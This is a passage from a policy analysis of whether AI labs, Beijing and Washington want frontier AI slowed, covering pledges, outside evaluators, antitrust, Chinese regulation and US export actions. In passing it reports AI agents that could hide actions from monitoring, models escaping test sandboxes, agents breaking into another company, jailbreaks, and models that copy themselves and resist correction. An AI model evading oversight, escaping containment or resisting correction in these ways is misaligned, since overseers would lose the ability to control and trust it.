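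On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the critical level in hacking. It tightened its monitoring and kept many Astra workloads paused. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework, and 16 days later it released Astra. The model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

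OpenAI could argue that it kept its pledge, since it paused some development and built better controls. But it decided for itself when the controls were good enough, and it was rewriting the rule at the time. A competitor would have had no way to object. A promise that a lab can interpret and amend by itself gives other labs little reason to hold back, even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

### Outside evaluators and departing staff

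The labs have since let outsiders see more. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

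This access has already produced unwelcome findings. In October METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg.

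Letting outsiders publish its faults is risky for a company about to sell shares, so this is probably the best evidence so far that the labs want others to be able to check their claims. The arrangement is also close to what Anthropic's condition for a pause would require. However, the evaluators look for dangers inside one lab, and the role described in the two announcements does not include assuring a rival that the lab is keeping to an agreed pace.

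According to the Center for AI Safety, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary.

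Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, and both people who resigned had seen the companies from the inside. Robinson's complaint is particularly awkward for OpenAI, because other labs and governments would depend on its safety reports. But two resignations can't show what most of the pair's colleagues think, and many people with similar fears have stayed.

No formal slowdown has followed. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to set up a shared pacing framework "immediately" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the framework and independent bodies would verify it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Altman and Amodei both called for slower development later that month,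 but by early December the labs had announced no such framework, and Anthropic had released another pair of top models in November. Gizmodo accused the labs of "paying lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they trained and deployed new models, in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*.

### Why both kinds of company say "only if the others do"

A lab that keeps releasing models may still be sincere when it says it would stop if the others did, because even a sincere lab will race if it thinks its rivals are unlikely to hold back. An insincere lab will race in any case. It will say the same thing to gain some goodwill, expecting never to have to act on it.

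An outsider therefore learns very little from the statement. An outsider might think a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and assume that all sincere labs and nine in ten insincere ones would make the conditional promise. Hearing it should then raise their estimate that the lab is sincere from 50 per cent to only about 53. An action that 60 per cent of sincere labs would take, but only 15 per cent of insincere ones, should raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. If the lab could have taken that action and did not, the estimate should fall from 50 to 32 per cent.

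When a lab says it would stop if the others did, its most informative actions concern that condition. A sincere lab wants the others to stop and will work to make that possible, whereas an insincere lab benefits if the condition stays vague and unlikely to be met. A lab could say which test results would make it stop and let an outside body decide whether a model had reached them, so that a refusal to stop would be obvious. It could also let evaluators report its use of computing power to its competitors before those competitors did the same, or support a law that would bind it as tightly as anyone else.

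A deposit of the kind Patell and Guest thought promising for governments would be stronger evidence of sincerity still, and a company's money is easier to hold than a state's. An insincere lab would hesitate to stake several billion dollars on auditors never finding a forbidden training run, because it would be hoping to carry one out.

How a company behaves while a rival is paused would also help show whether it is sincere. When OpenAI announced in August that its largest training run was on hold, an opportunistic competitor had a reason to speed up. Anthropic had paused some training that month, but because of its own incidents, so its response is little evidence of how it would treat a rival that had stopped first.

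### What antitrust law allows

Even two sincere labs could break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest violations, and prosecutors often don't have to prove that it harmed anyone. A court could well see a joint delay in training as such a limit, because it would keep better models off the market. Companies that violate the law can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

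Good intentions would not necessarily protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Court held that it could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A pacing agreement would invite much the same argument. Its defenders could argue that a temporary, audited safety limit is different, and courts usually treat shared technical standards more leniently than limits on production. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

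In 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that all the leading labs pause certain work when any one of them found dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it also names antitrust law as a major obstacle. Penington mentioned antitrust when signing the July statement, and Anthropic asked in August for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable.

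Antitrust law allows each lab to pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The labs may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, which is one innocent reason the signatories may have addressed their request to Washington. Congress could exempt safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence, but officials would have to decide that AI pacing qualified.

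Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle, but also a convenient excuse for a lab that would rather not slow down. The Justice Department lets companies describe a planned agreement and ask whether it would challenge them. A lab that wanted a joint slowdown could draft an agreement that names its limits and auditors, and submit it for review. The request would take little effort, so it would be only modest evidence of good faith, but if the department approved the agreement, the labs could no longer cite antitrust law as a reason not to slow down.

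## Whether China's leaders want restraint

Chinese officials now often say that people must stay in control of AI, but they have not called for anyone to build it more slowly. A government that feared losing control of AI might well want more time, but a government can also want firm control over an industry it is trying to speed up.

Rules that make Chinese companies give something up are better evidence of what Beijing wants than speeches are. What the companies do and what the state pays for are better evidence still.

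### What officials have said

Xi Jinping's words matter most because officials at every level repeat them and write policy to fit. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where governments also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four points. In one, Xi said AI should be "always under human control", with laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep it there, and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese writers often make about American chip controls. Xi listed openness and innovation before safety, and the summary contains no call for a slower pace.

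The most alarming language came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

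The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the warning was probably deliberate, because the editors ran the passage again eleven days later on the journal's website, 求是网, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

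Qing Yuan's remedy is more informative about restraint than the warning is. The essay complains that technology keeps outpacing governance and proposes speeding up governance, with better tools for spotting risks and tracing flaws. Qing Yuan also wants safety red lines, without saying where to draw them, and reasonable room for companies to experiment.

It is harder to tell whether the post that set conditions for the September talks reflects the views of China's leaders. It appeared on 30 August on Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, China Central Television. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent vehicle for official policy thinking. Beijing can use such an account to make a demand and later drop it without much embarrassment, and it seems to have done something like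 that here. According to the post, Washington had to prove that its rules bound American companies before any "substantive" discussions could begin. The two governments still held their first AI dialogue within a month, more than a year before the outside audits that Illinois will require.

Much of the post attacks Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) opens by asking how a firm convinced that it was saving humanity had become synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". The post is useful evidence of how Chinese state media regard the company, but it reveals very little about whether Beijing fears AI.

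In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay naming six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), The Straits Times reports that Chen also wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. As the head of an intelligence service, Chen has an obvious interest in describing foreign technology as a threat, but his fear of American hacking tools is easy to believe.

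Beijing has rejected American appeals to slow down, but it has not had to answer an offer of equal restraint. In September, China's foreign ministry attacked an appeal in which Dario Amodei called, in part, for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Any Chinese government would have rejected that, including one that wanted a mutual slowdown.

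Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has come closer than any other Chinese official to endorsing restraint. He told *Newsweek* that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). But an ambassador talking to an American magazine has good reason to sound agreeable. In the same interview, Xie described the relationship as a race in which the two countries keep catching up with each other, which does not suggest that either is slowing down.

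### What "loss of control" means

Washington and Beijing could easily sign a statement that people must keep control of AI while meaning different things by it. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, likewise found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what kind of control they have in mind.

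According to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, "controllability" has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. But the term can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. At least four of its meanings matter for a bargain on restraint, and they call for different remedies.

| Sense | What a failure would look like | Natural remedy |
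|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists correction | Alignment research and limits on training |
| Operational | An agent deletes files or makes payments that nobody approved | Ways to block the agent and undo the damage |
| Political | A chatbot spreads ideas that undermine the Party | Content filters and registration |
| Cybersecurity | Hackers or a foreign model get into a power grid | Stronger defences and less foreign technology |

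Only loss of control in the technical sense gives a government much reason to slow frontier AI development. In the political sense, a model would be out of control if it helped users organise protests, even if it obeyed its developer perfectly. The signatories of the July statement were worried about models that hide their real goals from their developers, and such a model would pass a content test if it gave approved answers to every political question.

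Chinese regulators do use the technical sense. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework that, according to The Straits Times, did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected the principle to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

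The idea is well established in Beijing and was present there before the American labs raised alarms in 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much it matters to the people in charge compared with the other three senses. Negotiators could learn something by discussing cases instead of definitions. They might ask whether an agent that escaped a test but did no damage would count as a loss of control, and whether the answer would change if the agent belonged to a Chinese company.

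### What the rules require

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), likened the plan to fitting AI with a safety valve. It also mentioned a view that the framework was among the most comprehensive in the world, which is premature because officials are still preparing the law.

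Wang was just as concerned not to burden the industry. Companies would get transition periods, guidance on compliance and regulatory "sandboxes", in which they could try new products under looser rules. Officials would also revise outdated rules. A government might present its new law this way if it wanted safer products, but it would be unlikely to do so if it wanted to slow AI down.

China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States, mostly when a product reaches the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to check, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety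 organisation Concordia AI, says in its introduction that China's testing requirements for consumer products are stronger than any American requirement but roughly match what leading American companies do anyway. It adds that national standards explicitly cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. This is a large gap if the main danger is recursive self-improvement, because that would happen inside a lab, on models nobody outside has seen. A Chinese lab whose unreleased prototype escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, could have complied fully with the measures until then.

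Newer rules deal more directly with AI that acts on its own. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers of agents must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but that greater autonomy raises the standard of care that developers and providers owe. This gives companies a reason to be careful with agents they sell, but again does much less about a model they keep to themselves.

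Outside checks are mostly optional. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments, and that officials expect outside researchers to test open models. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its labs, a measure Anthropic has advocated. China founded its counterpart to the British and American testing institutes in February 2025. When the Carnegie Endowment studied it that year, its main role was to represent China abroad.

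These rules show that Beijing is willing to make companies delay product launches, at some cost to the companies. But none of the rules limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a lab may use to train it, so they are evidence that Beijing wants control, and only very indirect evidence that it wants restraint.

### How the labs behave

China's AI rules have not made its models especially hard to misuse. In China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, researchers got around DeepSeek's safeguards in about five minutes, while Britain's AI Security Institute found that some of the models it tested took up to seven hours to break. One likely reason is that China's rules have pushed companies to test hardest for political content.

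A Chinese lab has also had a containment failure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the British institute in August, The Straits Times reported. The incident happened during an outside test and apparently did much less harm than OpenAI's in July, but it undermines the belief, which the Center for American Progress attributes to Party leaders, that Chinese labs have AI under control.

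In what looks more like restraint, Moonshot then removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so removing the material gave up about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

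A lab that cared only about its rankings wouldn't have done this. It was also a sensible way to protect an open-weight model, because users can fairly easily remove a model's habit of refusing, but teaching it something it never learned is harder. Still, the sacrifice was small, since the model matched an Anthropic model from June at hacking. Moonshot also had a commercial motive, because officials in Washington were alarmed about Chinese models and many of the company's potential customers are American. Nothing suggests that Beijing ordered the decision, so it is better evidence about Moonshot than about China's leaders.

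Other labs talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process *Qiushi* expressed concern about. According to the blogger jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, their leaders could pursue self-improvement without bad faith, because they would expect it to produce better products, not a system beyond anyone's control.

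The state is meanwhile paying for more AI. Cities compete to subsidise it, and Beijing's municipal government offers vouchers for computing power, according to Lawfare. In July Xi put the core industries of the "smart economy" at no less than one trillion yuan and promoted a national initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy. China also wants to write the technical rules. It has led work on 78 international AI standards, 29 general and 49 for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Some of these cover security and trustworthiness, so China's ambition to lead isn't always at odds with safety, but it does show that the country is preparing for much more AI.

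The best evidence that China isn't in an all-out AI race is its refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. The introduction to the Cognitive Revolution interview asks why a country in such a race wouldn't take every chip it could get. But China might have turned down second-rate foreign chips to create a market for its own manufacturers, which would put it in a stronger position to race later.

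### Giving models away

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, and the state encourages them to do so. Xi called for open source in his speech, and Wang Ruomeng said in November that China would keep encouraging openness during its current five-year plan. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as part of China's contribution to governing AI. Chinese open models made up 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face cited by 凤凰网. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

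This policy is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. A government that expected a model to become dangerous within a year or two would probably want to be able to withdraw it, and a lab gives up that ability when it publishes the weights.

Publishing model weights is also hard to reconcile with a plan to win a decisive advantage in secret. A country hoping to dominate the world with AI would keep its best systems to itself, as the leading American labs largely do. When a Chinese lab publishes its weights, foreigners can test the model and see roughly how far China has got. Outsiders could test Kimi K3's hacking abilities and safeguards so thoroughly partly because Moonshot had published the weights.

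The simplest explanation for China's openness is that it suits a country in second place. Open models win users abroad, undercut American companies' prices and give foreign developers a reason to rely on Chinese technology. These benefits don't depend on any view about extinction. The policy does suggest that Beijing thinks today's models are safe enough to release, and Beijing could change it if a Chinese model became the world's best or caused a serious accident. Some experts cited by the Center for American Progress already read Xi's remarks on control as a hint that China might restrict its open models if security problems arose.

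### Fear for the regime

The argument that Beijing has a real interest in controlling AI starts with the Party's wish to stay in power. Chen Yixin's essay supports this argument, as does much of the regulation, which puts protecting the Party's hold on information first. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that praises open AI in public but privately fears a closed American model it cannot obtain.

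China's leaders may worry more about growing public anxiety over AI than about the technology itself. In *Technological trade-offs*, Sheehan finds it difficult to know which concerns them. A state think-tank found that the share of Chinese workers who feared losing their jobs to AI rose from 49 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Sheehan's article also notes that Xi raised a possible technical loss of control over frontier AI in a speech early in 2026, perhaps for the first time, so both worries have reached China's top leadership.

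Different fears about AI lead to different policies. A Party afraid of unemployment might delay driverless taxis in some cities while funding larger training runs. One afraid of hacking might want to reach the frontier faster to get equally good defensive tools. Only a Party that thought its own labs could lose control of a model would have a selfish reason to slow them down, and China's leaders have given little sign of believing that.

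According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders tend to treat technology as a source of growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and to reassert control when they feel strong. In late 2026 they had reason to feel both, because China's models were only months behind the best American ones but its chips were perhaps years behind. If the pattern holds, leaders who felt more secure would regulate Chinese labs more strictly, and American limits on chip sales would make stricter regulation less likely. Washington has good reason, though, to be suspicious of any argument for selling China more chips.

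### Safety as diplomacy

Sceptics can point out that Beijing's safety language fits its other aims. Qing Yuan blames repeated rounds of export controls for the low trust between the great powers, and says this has held back work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay proposes starting cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects are worthwhile, but they would do nothing about the threat to human survival that the essay describes. China would also give up almost nothing by joining them, so they would be poor evidence of good faith.

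The new organisation in Shanghai has a similar emphasis. Its founding signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and its stated job is to help countries build their capacity to use AI, not to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Fortune (2026) that the organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its focus on helping other countries use more AI suggests that slowing AI down is not the Chinese government's first concern.

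But diplomacy doesn't fully explain these warnings. The CAC described power-seeking AI in technical documents for Chinese developers in 2024, well before Washington and Beijing were seriously discussing the subject. *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, who have no influence over American chip policy. If the leadership regarded the danger as a foreign talking point, it would have little reason to let the journal frighten them with it.

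Both explanations are probably true. China's leaders probably want AI that they can control, for their own reasons, and they also use that wish to argue against chip limits and to court other countries. There is much less evidence that they want frontier AI development to slow down, since almost nothing the state has done in the name of safety has slowed its own AI development.

Outsiders also have less evidence about Chinese labs than about American ones. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the country's debate about AI is quiet because of control rather than consent. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies were able to voice their worries in an open letter, and two well-placed people were able to leave their jobs and criticise their employers. A Chinese researcher with the same fears would take a much larger risk by speaking out, so silence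 from Chinese labs is weak evidence of what people inside them believe.

### Evidence that would settle more

The coming AI law should help show whether China's leaders want restraint. If it covers models that labs use only internally and lets officials stop a training run, Beijing will have accepted a real burden on its own companies. A law that covers only services offered to the public could come from a government worried just about content and consumer safety.

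A blocked release would be even stronger evidence that China's leaders want restraint. If regulators made a leading company withhold a new model's weights because of what the model could do, the state would be giving up users and prestige abroad for safety, which is a much bigger sacrifice than filtering a few topics out of the training data.

How Beijing handles its own AI accidents would also help show what it fears. Wang Ruomeng wants companies to disclose incidents, and the two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting them. A prompt, detailed warning that a Chinese model had escaped its developer would embarrass the Party and contradict its claim to have its labs under control. A government using safety mainly for show would therefore withhold such warnings and pass on only those about American models.

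The most direct test of the diplomatic explanation is how China responds to US decisions on chip export limits. If Washington refused to ease the limits at all and China still sent technical experts to discuss how models escape control, its interest would look genuine. If Washington eased them and Chinese officials then lost interest in the talks, the sceptics would have been right.

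## Whether Washington wants restraint, and whether it and the companies trust each other

President Trump opposed AI regulation at the start of 2026 and still opposed it in late November. In between, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for several weeks and got OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. Washington can evidently hold back an American lab when it wants to. Whether it could promise Beijing to do so is much less clear, because officials have acted case by case, under secret rules and legal powers that may not extend that far.

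### Trump's position through the year

Trump began his second term in 2025 by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight, and took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 21 May he called off the signing, to which the White House had already invited AI executives (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). He signed a nearly identical text twelve days later, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main change gave officials up to 30 days, instead of 90, to examine a new model before its release.

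In late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Trump said, "We're looking at controls," but added that he did not want restrictions that would put the United States second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). By 14 September he was calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same series of posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

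Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

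News agencies heard that last remark differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "globalist" regulation. If that is right, he was mainly objecting to international rules, which would make a bargain with China less likely than a general dislike of regulation would. In the same sentence, he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which covers both international rules and regulation in general.

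Throughout the year Trump wanted to stay ahead of China and resisted any rule that would bind the government or the labs in advance. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist from the start, who by September had come to see the safety warnings as an attack on his legacy. How much danger he would admit changed from month to month, so his words are poor evidence of what he would do in a crisis. His November remarks are at least consistent with each other. He seems willing to accept light safeguards that he controls, but an agreed cap on training would limit his choices as well as the companies'.

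### What the June order covers

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could volunteer such a model for government examination before giving it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

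All of this concerns hacking ability and release. The review would not cover a model that hid its goals from its developer if the model was mediocre at hacking, and the order does not limit training or the use of models inside a lab. China's rules have much the same gap. The order shows that Washington fears what attackers could do with American models, but it is only weak evidence that Washington wants anyone to develop them more slowly.

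Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A secret ban on sharing could rule out the joint testing that Beijing has suggested.

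### Holding back American models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models entirely, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous.

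Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman announced as "Bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch twelve days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a lab that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product can hardly refuse a request. The Center opposes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which does not, came to the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced the delay.

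These delays are the best evidence that Washington would accept some restraint. A government that cared only about beating China would not have held back the country's best models while leaving Chinese ones alone. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the policy could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Officials accepted that risk without asking Beijing for anything in return, which weakens the claim that America cannot pause because China won't. However, the delays lasted only weeks, and the labs could keep training. Officials also wanted to keep hacking tools away from attackers, a goal that a government set on winning the race would share.

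Transformer found it hard to tell whether the action against Anthropic was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The GPT-5.6 delay counts somewhat against the second explanation, because OpenAI was on better terms with the government and still had to wait. But OpenAI could keep serving selected customers. Dislike of Anthropic may explain why it was treated more harshly, even if the worry about hacking was genuine.

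### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. When Anthropic's military contract came up for renewal, a dispute arose over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign competitors. Anthropic sued in response.

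The Pentagon's side of the contract dispute has a reasonable case. Elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and a general would not want to discover in the middle of a war that a supplier had forbidden something the law allowed. But the department could have bought from another supplier. Instead it treated an American company as a security threat for refusing to change a contract, which showed every other lab that it might be treated the same way if it disagreed.

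OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight firms, not including Anthropic, to deploy AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. The firms were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

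The Fudan researchers think such agreements will make AI harder to govern, because more of the work will happen out of sight. This would be a problem for any inspection scheme that tries to account for nearly all advanced chips, since the Pentagon would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a classified data centre. Running a finished model there is less worrying than training a new one, but inspectors outside the building would have trouble telling which was happening. The agreements also give the military a direct interest in better models, and so a reason to oppose a slowdown.

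Trump's view of Anthropic changed quickly. On 19 June, a week after the suspension began, an interviewer asked Trump whether he still saw the company as a threat to national security. He replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," and described a meeting with Dario Amodei at the G7 summit (Burg, 2026, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*). The change was good for Anthropic, but companies cannot plan around a judgement that a single meeting might reverse.

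### What the labs risk by being candid

On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other executives, and announced that the companies had signed a voluntary accord. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord would include internal and external reviews of the companies' technology, but that no details were available at first. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Two weeks earlier he had asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He seems to trust the labs to control their models, but not to be honest about why the models need controlling.

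The Super Intelligence Force followed five days later. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, Axios reported.

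The labs are supposed to speak frankly to a task force co-led by the head of the FTC, which is investigating them. Regulators often both consult and investigate an industry, and the FTC has good reason to ask how one company's agents came to break into another. But a lab's lawyers will notice that a subpoena can follow the disclosure of an incident.

Suppose a lab finds that one of its models has escaped a test and nobody outside the lab has noticed. If the lab reports the escape, officials will suspend the model and the lab will lose 10 units. If it hides the escape and someone finds out, it will lose 20. The lab then expects to lose less by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. If officials instead responded to an honest report by requiring repairs that lost the lab 2 units, reporting would be the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was above 10 per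 cent. Punishing concealment more heavily would also help, but only if the government had a way to find what labs were hiding.

Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The June order gives AI labs weaker protection. It calls for confidentiality and limits on how officials use a model they examine, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab could not sue under the order if its secrets leaked or its candour led to a suspension.

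The FTC's inquiry could still make the labs' promises more believable. The agency can act against companies that deceive the public, so a lab that publicly promised to limit its training and then secretly exceeded the limit might face a case. The threat of a case would help a competitor or a foreign government rely on the promise. It would also give every lab a reason to promise as little as possible, or to keep using words like "expect".

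### How this looks from Beijing

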